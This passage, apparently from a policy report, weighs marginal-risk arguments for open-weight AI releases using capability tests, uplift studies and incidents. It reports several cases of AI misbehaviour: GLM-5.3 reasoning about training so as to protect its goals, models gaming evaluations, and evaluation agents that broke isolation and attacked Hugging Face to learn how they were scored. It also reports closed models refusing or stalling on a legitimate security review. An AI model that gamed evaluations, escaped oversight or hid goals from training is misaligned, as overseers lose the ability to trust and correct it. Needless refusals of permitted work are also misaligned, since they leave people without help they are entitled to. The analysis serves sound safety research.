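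Companies have chosen different baselines. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, compares company thresholds for biological risk. It reports that Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, while Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools. A fixed year keeps the baseline from rising as AI improves, which could hide an increase in absolute danger. But the Frontier Model Forum also thought a fixed year might prove too inflexible in the long run. In 2035, comparing a new model with the internet of 2023 would reveal little about the effect of that one release.

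The Frontier Model Forum's later report, *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), adds the commercial objection that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It calls the opposite danger "risk creep". The industry has not settled on an answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes developers' baselines as inconsistent, and Meta's baseline changed between its two frameworks.

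### Ten small releases

The following example of risk creep again uses invented numbers. The yearly risk of an attack starts at 1.0%. Developers publish ten open models in turn, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk. Every developer's framework forbids any release that adds more than 0.2 percentage points.

| Release | Yearly risk afterward | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
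|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 0.1 point | 0.1 point |
| Second | 1.2% | 0.1 point | 0.2 point |
| Third | 1.3% | 0.1 point | 0.3 point, over the limit |
| Tenth | 2.0% | 0.1 point | 1.0 point, over the limit |

If each developer compares its model with the previous release, all ten models pass and the risk doubles. If they use the fixed starting point instead, the third model fails and the risk stays at 1.2%, provided everyone follows the rule.

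*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release against the one before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same objection to any baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, because each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.ai, also write that small increases can compound across releases, and they recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change.

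A defender can reasonably reply that once nine models are out, the risk is already 1.9%, and withholding the tenth would prevent only a further 0.1-point increase. A fixed baseline would make the tenth developer withhold its model because of the earlier 0.9-point increase, which it may not have contributed to. Attackers would still have the other nine models, and the public would lose any benefits of the tenth.

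The reply is correct about the tenth release alone. But a framework is a rule for a series of releases, so whether the reply works as a defense of one depends on who published the other nine. If ten companies published one model each, no company's framework could have prevented more than 0.1 point. If one company published all ten, it added the full point itself and cannot use its earlier releases to excuse the next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies have not made clear whether a baseline should include their own earlier models or only those of competitors. A company could leave its own models out of the baseline and count its releases together. Its third model would then fail the 0.2-point limit, but it would not have to answer for its rivals' models. This would keep small increases from adding up unchecked within one company, though not across the industry.

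The argument has a further difficulty when several developers would each be enough to cause the harm. One example, from an exchange under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer withdraws, the chance is still 96%. Each can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, although it would create a risk of 80% if it were the only developer.

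*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) describes a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The analogy shows why a company that publishes the tenth model may not be excused on the grounds that the harm would have happened anyway, though it doesn't show that withholding the model would save many lives.

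### When another model really is a substitute

The defender's reply also assumes that a company's release doesn't help attackers if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. Williams and colleagues say this holds only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. All three conditions can fail. For example, an attacker may use a famous model without realizing that an obscure one is more helpful, or combine two models that are good at different parts of a task.

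Similar open models probably come closest to meeting these conditions, since someone who can run one can often run another. The argument is much weaker for accidental harm to ordinary users. If two models give dangerous medical advice, the second harms its own users however many people already use the first.

A release can also change what other companies do. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of them could weaken their safeguards if a rival offered similar capabilities with less protection. An open release might therefore add 0.1 point directly, and more by leading several closed companies to relax their safeguards. A developer that counts only what attackers do with its own weights will miss this indirect effect.

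Other industries use comparisons differently. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That standard becomes stricter as technology gets safer, whereas a baseline that includes careless rivals' models allows standards to weaken. A regulator would probably not accept weaker safety measures from an airline because a competitor had more crashes.

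### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model may avert its added risk only until another developer publishes a similar one, which could happen soon. The reply about the tenth model treats withholding as permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. If an equal open model would appear in six months, withholding averts only six months of the added risk. At 0.1 percentage points a year, that is a total of 0.05 points, or five expected deaths if an attack would kill 10,000 people. If no equal model would appear for ten years, withholding would avert about one point, or 100 expected deaths.

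How soon a comparable model will be released therefore matters as much as the size of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, but the relevant interval is between this open model and the next comparable open one, which may be much shorter. That interval depends partly on the decision to release this model, since a competitor may feel freer to publish once someone else has.

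A company's forecast that competitors will soon release similar models can be circular. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Each expects the other to publish within six months, concludes that withholding its own model would achieve little, and publishes now. Both predictions come true only because both companies acted on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies measure marginal risk against the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

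Even a short delay can avert harm after it ends. Defenders might use the six months to repair software, improve the screening of DNA orders or learn what the model can do. If that work halves the 0.1-point yearly risk for two years after the equal model arrives, it averts another 0.1 point. The delay then averts 0.15 point in total, three times the result of the simple calculation.

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for a related interval, the time between when a new capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. It wanted the government to measure the runway because restrictions work best before anyone has published a capability. A developer that withholds a model at the open frontier may lengthen the runway, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it. NTIA conceded that the government then lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of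 the risks.

Delay also does harm, some of it to defenders, who need strong models too, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter argued. If defenders have no other access to a model that strong, much of the time gained by keeping it private is wasted. It may be better to let selected defenders use the model first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A framework could require a period of early access without forbidding open release.

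### Irreversibility and better tools

Because publication is irreversible, waiting has some value whenever the company may learn something important. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model adds 0.05 point of yearly risk and a 10% chance that it adds 0.55 point. The expected addition is 0.1 point, the same as before. If six months of testing would reveal which is true, the company could publish in the first case and withhold in the second. The expected yearly addition after testing would be 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045 point, less than half the addition from publishing at once.

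A defender can answer that the gain disappears if a competitor publishes an equally capable model at the end of the six months. That is right unless the test results lead the competitor to withhold its model too. Irreversibility therefore matters more the further ahead a company is of other open-weight developers.

Marginal risk is also harder to estimate because tools improve after release. People may find better ways to fine-tune the weights, connect the model to other software, or run it cheaply. A model that adds 0.1 point at release might add 0.3 point two years later, so the company should estimate the risk over the period when people will use the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training, rather than by how it behaves when released.

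But a two-year-old model may add no risk if newer open models are more useful to attackers, however much the tools around it have improved. Defenders' tools improve as well. The increase in danger after release matters most if the model remains the best one available to attackers for a long time, or if its developer keeps replacing it with a stronger one.

### What kind of threshold follows

The argument from marginal risk supports a threshold set relative to what already exists, and that threshold need not be high. If the limit is 0.2 point, a model that adds 0.5 point beyond everything now available fails under all three baselines, including the one most favorable to release. The first company to publish a dangerous capability is in that position, so an honest marginal assessment may require it not to publish, even though a later company would be allowed to publish the same capability.

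Tse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They reserve the most intensive testing and outside audit for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, and recommend lighter measures for models well below it. This fits the idea that an imitator adds less risk. However, as with Meta's first framework, this relative test on its own would never apply the strictest rules to a developer that always stays behind the frontier. Tse and colleagues mean to close that gap with separate red lines for outcomes they consider unacceptable and with the periodic review of cumulative trends.

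The argument does not fully answer the charge. It can show that a particular release was reasonable, but a company with no framework could defend the same release in the same way. To support a framework, a defender has to show that its rules would allow releases that add little risk and stop those that add a lot. Such rules need a stated baseline, a limit and a period over which to count the risk. The argument gives little support to a light framework that leaves these to the company's judgment, since the company can choose whichever comparison permits the release.

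The formula also does not specify who checks the estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that a company comparing itself with a rival must judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards, then work out whether relaxing its own safeguards would raise the total risk. Competitive pressure may bias all three judgments. Open weights make part of this easier, because any competent tester can download the existing models and measure the baseline. But before release, only the developer and those it gives access can test the new model, and NTIA noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after release.

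Companies have done little to help outsiders check these judgments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve of its companies below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify. OpenAI's clause on competitors, quoted by Williams and colleagues, is more demanding than most. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. An open-weight developer could similarly promise to publish its baseline and its estimate, but it would have to let outsiders check them before releasing the weights.

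## Tests of how much danger open models add

A developer that defends a release by arguing that it adds little risk has to show how little it adds, using three kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a simulated network. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people attempting a harmful task. Records of harm count real attacks in which someone used the model. These records come closest to measuring the risk a release adds, but most of the evidence about open-weight models comes from capability tests.

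A high score on a capability test doesn't show how much risk a model adds. The model gives no uplift if its users could get equal help elsewhere or can't use what it provides. Uplift causes no harm if defenses hold or if nobody with bad intentions exploits it. A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's full capabilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI took that last condition seriously when it prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and rewarded the model for doing well on them with web browsing. For cybersecurity, it trained the model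 on capture-the-flag challenges, the hacking puzzles that Meta also uses.

They then compared these versions with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, which was itself below the "High" threshold of OpenAI's safety framework in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded from the comparison with open models that gpt-oss might add slightly to what such models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it.

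Zhang gives figures for one biology test, which covers troubleshooting and practical know-how that experts seldom write down. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model. Two open Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. So gpt-oss added little on this test partly because open models were already close to expert level, which is less reassuring than if gpt-oss had been weak.

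OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High, even with the company's own advanced training tools. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

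Asking both questions is better than asking either alone. The second is a marginal comparison, so it can let risk creep up over successive releases, while the first holds the model to a fixed standard.

Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Their case was good for its time, because they had tried hard to make the model dangerous, with better tools than most attackers have, and had compared it with real alternatives. But OpenAI tested its own product and judged the results itself. It also measured only the model's capabilities and did not test how much gpt-oss would help a person carry out an attack.

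### Biology since 2025

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Models of that period could answer troubleshooting questions on tests almost as well as experts, so perhaps the novices lacked manual skill, didn't know what to ask, or couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

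The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weaker evidence against a moderate one, which a trial of this size can easily miss. For example, if AI help doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of 153 people split evenly between the two groups would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. It would almost always detect an increase from 10% to 40%. A doubling would matter a great deal if the task were a step toward a biological weapon.

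The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and a null result for novices doesn't carry over to well-resourced groups, which have trained staff and equipment.

The dangers of closed models have since become harder to rule out. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. In the same month David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a problem for developers who defend a release by showing that it adds little danger.

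Open models have stayed close behind closed ones in general scientific knowledge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest closed models of that spring, scored 92.9%. The gap was wider on harder olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Neither test covers the skills needed to make a weapon.

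CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The test recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. It therefore measures the strength of the model's safeguards and doesn't measure capability or uplift.

In biology, the premise that open releases add little risk was plausible in 2025. It is now unproven, though it may still be true. Laboratory work requires materials and practical skill as well as information, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that this is a real obstacle. But a developer cannot use results for gpt-oss or the models of mid-2025 to show that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 adds little risk. It would have to repeat OpenAI's two comparisons with the new model, and preferably run a similar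 trial with skilled participants as well as beginners.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Testers have published much more on cybersecurity, and their tests cover newer models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far the best open models lag behind closed ones. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from what a data analyst might manage to what usually takes a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

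In the second kind of test, a model must carry out a whole attack in a simulated network. The main test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than separate tasks.

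CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, judging it as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt to hack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These results measure capability, and the lag does not translate directly into added risk. An open model several months behind the frontier can still add a good deal of risk if safeguards keep attackers from using the better closed models. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems using the strongest closed models.

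The best recent result for defenders of open weights came from tests of Kimi K3, which was released the month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, achieved it on 20 on average.

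In the simulated network the difference was smaller. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulation has no human defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3 would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

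*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 news analysis, took the result of none in 41 as a sign that people might be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants. Evidence about GLM-5.3 itself soon weakened that inference.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The score counts partial progress as well as complete exploits, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever achieving arbitrary code execution.

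| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

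The two figures for GLM-5.2 show that results differ by a few points between testers, so small gaps in the table mean little. The rise from 32% to 54% among open models within about a month is too large to be explained by differences between testers. Z.ai had an interest in a high score, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

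In September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In those tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected defenders because of its capabilities. About four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits, and then put its weights online.

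Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases the hacking ability available to criminals, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. The capability result supports the claim about criminals better than the safeguard result does, because skilled attackers can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. Weak safeguards matter mainly because they also make misuse possible for people without that skill and people who use the model through a hosting service.

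Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous, which is a good reason to look for outside confirmation of its findings. Fasano and colleagues cite a separate September 17 assessment in which CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's commercial interest is also a poor explanation for the capability finding, since a company gains little by reporting that a cheaper rival nearly matches a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The comparison of safeguards makes Anthropic look better than the capability finding does, so it needs outside confirmation more.

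In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three it moved through several machines, repaired its own tools when they failed and extracted the target data. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular had not recorded a stronger result from an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

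Irregular also found that memorization may have inflated some high scores. In one test, researchers inserted flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that they examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what someone has changed, but this would not help it find a real undiscovered flaw, which would be in the original too. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models. It is a reason for caution about Z.ai's most impressive result, GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code. That score was slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5's.

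GLM-5.3 was clearly behind in other comparisons. In a timed test that Baptista and Chen describe, Z.ai reported that its model completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cybersecurity tests, and puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Open models therefore still trail closed ones, but they have reached a level that closed developers considered dangerous earlier in the year.

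None of these tests compared people with and without the model, so none is an uplift study. This matters less for hacking than for biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. When a model carries out a hacking attack by itself, the user only has to choose the target and supply access, so a capability test measures much of what an unskilled user would gain.

### Harm after release

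Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to the alarm over GLM-5.3 in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026). He pointed out that a month after the release, little serious harm had been publicly traced to the model. This is the right kind of evidence to ask for, because if someone predicts a wave of attacks from a capability test and no wave comes, something in the prediction is wrong.

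Earlier reporting gives the reply some support. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) covered security researchers' fears about GLM-5.2 but also reported that the AI-made exploits they had seen in real attacks were not yet very good. Lambert had earlier argued that critics of open weights wrongly treat a download as enough to reproduce a model's real-world performance, when running it also takes computing power and tools, according to a summary in 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*. This argument is fair for a lone amateur with a laptop, since GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, but less persuasive for an organized group. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and an attempt at a whole simulated network cost less than $50.

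One month without a serious attack publicly traced to GLM-5.3 is only modest evidence, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model seriously increases attacks. If it does, suppose there is a 30% chance each month that a serious attack comes to light and investigators publicly trace it to the model. One month without such a case should lower that person's estimate to about 41%, and six such months should lower it to about 11%. Lambert's argument therefore gets stronger with each month that passes without a case, as long as investigators have a reasonable chance of noticing one.

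With open weights, that chance may be low. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using its models to run much of an attack, but only because their requests passed through its service. Nobody keeps such records for a private copy. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that open models are valuable to organized crime because they can be used privately. Saxe says most criminal operations aren't held back by one difficult task, such as writing an exploit, and could gain more from a model that helps a little at every stage, with a person supervising a team of AI agents. If so, the harm might appear as more break-ins of a familiar kind, and investigators would have no particular reason to attribute them to GLM-5.3.

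The October findings from Irregular and from Japan's institute came after that first month, but they again concern capability. They make serious harm more plausible but don't show that any has happened. To find out whether the release increased harm, investigators would need to compare the number and severity of attacks before and after it, and separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of the closed models that improved over the same months.

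Until then, the capability tests are the best guide to whether an open release adds little risk of hacking. They supported that premise for gpt-oss in 2025 and, to a lesser degree, for Kimi K3, which improved on GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest exploits. They count against it for GLM-5.3, which was a large advance even over the open models already available, the comparison most favorable to Z.ai. Closed models offered comparable ability, but with safeguards or only to selected users. If those safeguards failed, GLM-5.3 would have added less risk. A later developer could still claim that a model about as strong as GLM-5.3 adds little risk, but could not claim this for one as capable as Mythos 5.

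## The record of outside scrutiny and security work

Meta's frameworks leave the release decision to people inside the company, and OpenAI judged its own tests of gpt-oss. Defenders of open weights reply that releasing the weights allows outside scrutiny. Once anyone can download a model, independent researchers can look for faults, publish what they find and build protections. In their view, a company can promise less in advance because many people will check its work afterward.

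Meta has argued alongside both of its frameworks that outside scrutiny of open models helps manage risk. In its 2025 announcement, Meta wrote that open release helps it anticipate and reduce risk because it learns from the community's independent assessments of its models. In version 2, Meta lists transparency as a major benefit of openness and expects independent inspection of open models to improve risk evaluation generally. Neither passage commits Meta to act on what the community finds.

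Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the education company Coursera, makes the broader claim in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Outsiders can find faults in an open model and can also use it to protect other systems. Defenders of light frameworks often treat these as one argument, but they are separate. Finding faults in a model might replace some of its developer's promises about it, while protecting other systems is a benefit to weigh against the danger of release.

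### Research on open models

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give R1 as an example of a release that made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. They cite work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which needed the weights to study R1's internal activity, and by Zhou and colleagues, who assessed how safely R1 responded to harmful requests. Most tests of the second kind require only paid access to a service, since the tester just sends requests and reads the replies.

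In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used GLM-5, an earlier open model from Z.ai, to check a method Anthropic had used to test whether its own models were gaming their evaluations. The method, called steering, adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction, which no ordinary service would have allowed the institute to do. According to gentic.news, the institute's researchers concluded that Anthropic had probably detected real gaming, but that safety claims based on steering call for caution until researchers better understand how unrelated patterns affect a model.

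This is a good example for defenders, because one company's open weights let a government body check another company's claims about closed models. But the researchers were studying a method, and they did not find a danger in GLM-5 that Z.ai had missed.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior, reported on a released model in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reading transcripts of standard behavioral tests, the researchers noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without any prompting, that its outputs might be used in training and that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. This "update-aware reasoning" matters because a model with goals its developer doesn't want could behave well during training, so that training leaves those goals alone, and pursue them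 after release. In these transcripts, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developer shared.

Højmark and Newman made the discovery by reading the model's reasoning, so they could have made it through a service that displayed all of that reasoning. Several closed services show only a summary. Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole text, so openness did help in that respect.

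The weights are less useful for explaining how the behavior arose. Højmark and Newman suspect that it developed from the model's habit, learned during reinforcement learning, of reasoning about how its work would be graded. To test that, researchers would want earlier versions of the model and records of its training, which are not included with the finished weights. Højmark and Newman therefore recommend studying such tendencies throughout training and urge developers who find this reasoning to disclose it.

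Apollo Research is trying to get that kind of access at a closed company. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine models during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Within three weeks, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it.

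An outsider with internal access to a closed company can therefore learn more than someone who downloads a model, but only while the company cooperates. Anyone can test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's cooperation, and Z.ai can't restrict that testing after an embarrassing result.

It is hard to say how much safety research depends on open weights. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing the models' risks, Casper (2025) says that open weights enable a lot of safety research and that the benefit is hard to overstate, but gives no figure. Casper does give a figure for models fine-tuned to lack safeguards, about 7,000 on Hugging Face, but this doesn't show that misuse outweighs research, since one good study may be worth more than thousands of uploads. A defender who calls open weights indispensable to safety research is therefore relying on examples and expert opinion.

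### The Hugging Face break-in

Defenders' favorite recent example from security work is a July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, which let the agents run their own code on one of the company's machines. They took control of that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models.

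The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account on July 16. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have the credentials revoked. OpenAI realized that its own agents were behind the attack only when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

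Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The requests included real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable and reports that the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

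The staff then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, decode the attacker's code, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) presented Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as fending off the attack. Hugging Face's own account supports only the claim that the model helped staff understand a break-in that had already succeeded. The company also had to close the flaws, rebuild machines and replace credentials. It credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion, but noze reports that the separate alerts were never connected during the attack.

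Hugging Face needed open weights, or at least a model it could run itself, for privacy. The logs referred to live credentials, and none of that data left the company. A closed provider could prevent the refusals by lifting its restrictions for a verified defender, but the two would have to arrange this before the emergency. Hugging Face similarly advised other defenders to have a capable in-house model vetted and ready before an incident. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

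Ng goes further and calls the episode a clear example of why open models make cyber defense easier. That seems right for this kind of investigation, but it doesn't follow that developers should have light frameworks. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job while trailing the best closed models by several months, so a rule that held back only stronger models would have left Hugging Face with the same tool. To use the episode as support, defenders of light frameworks would have to show that a stricter framework would have blocked GLM-5.2's release. The model's strong results on hacking tests make that conceivable, but nobody has shown it.

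The episode also counts against the idea that keeping dangerous systems closed safely contains them, because the attacking agents were in a closed developer's own evaluation. But open-weight developers also have to test their models, and could make the same mistake before publishing anything.

Ng describes a second case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Ng's team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, its open-source agent program, and tried Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng also reports hearing from several security officers frustrated by similar refusals.

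The team needed a model that would not refuse, but having the weights made little difference here because it could have used the same two models through a hosting service. The case shows that refusals can obstruct honest work. It doesn't show how much security the open models added, because models that don't refuse also help attackers and Ng doesn't report how many flaws the review found.

### Security work through restricted access

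Defenders can also get strong models without anyone publishing the weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview without releasing its weights. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software and gained a head start on attackers, who did not yet have comparable models. This is Anthropic's account of its own program, and the vulnerabilities found still have to be repaired, but finding them was a great deal of defensive work.

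Z.ai did similar work before a release. 吕 (2026) reports in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that since GLM-5.2 the company had worked with more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University and Tencent, to test real software. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines, and rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high severity. The teams had begun reporting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases by August 14, when Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but not yet released its weights.

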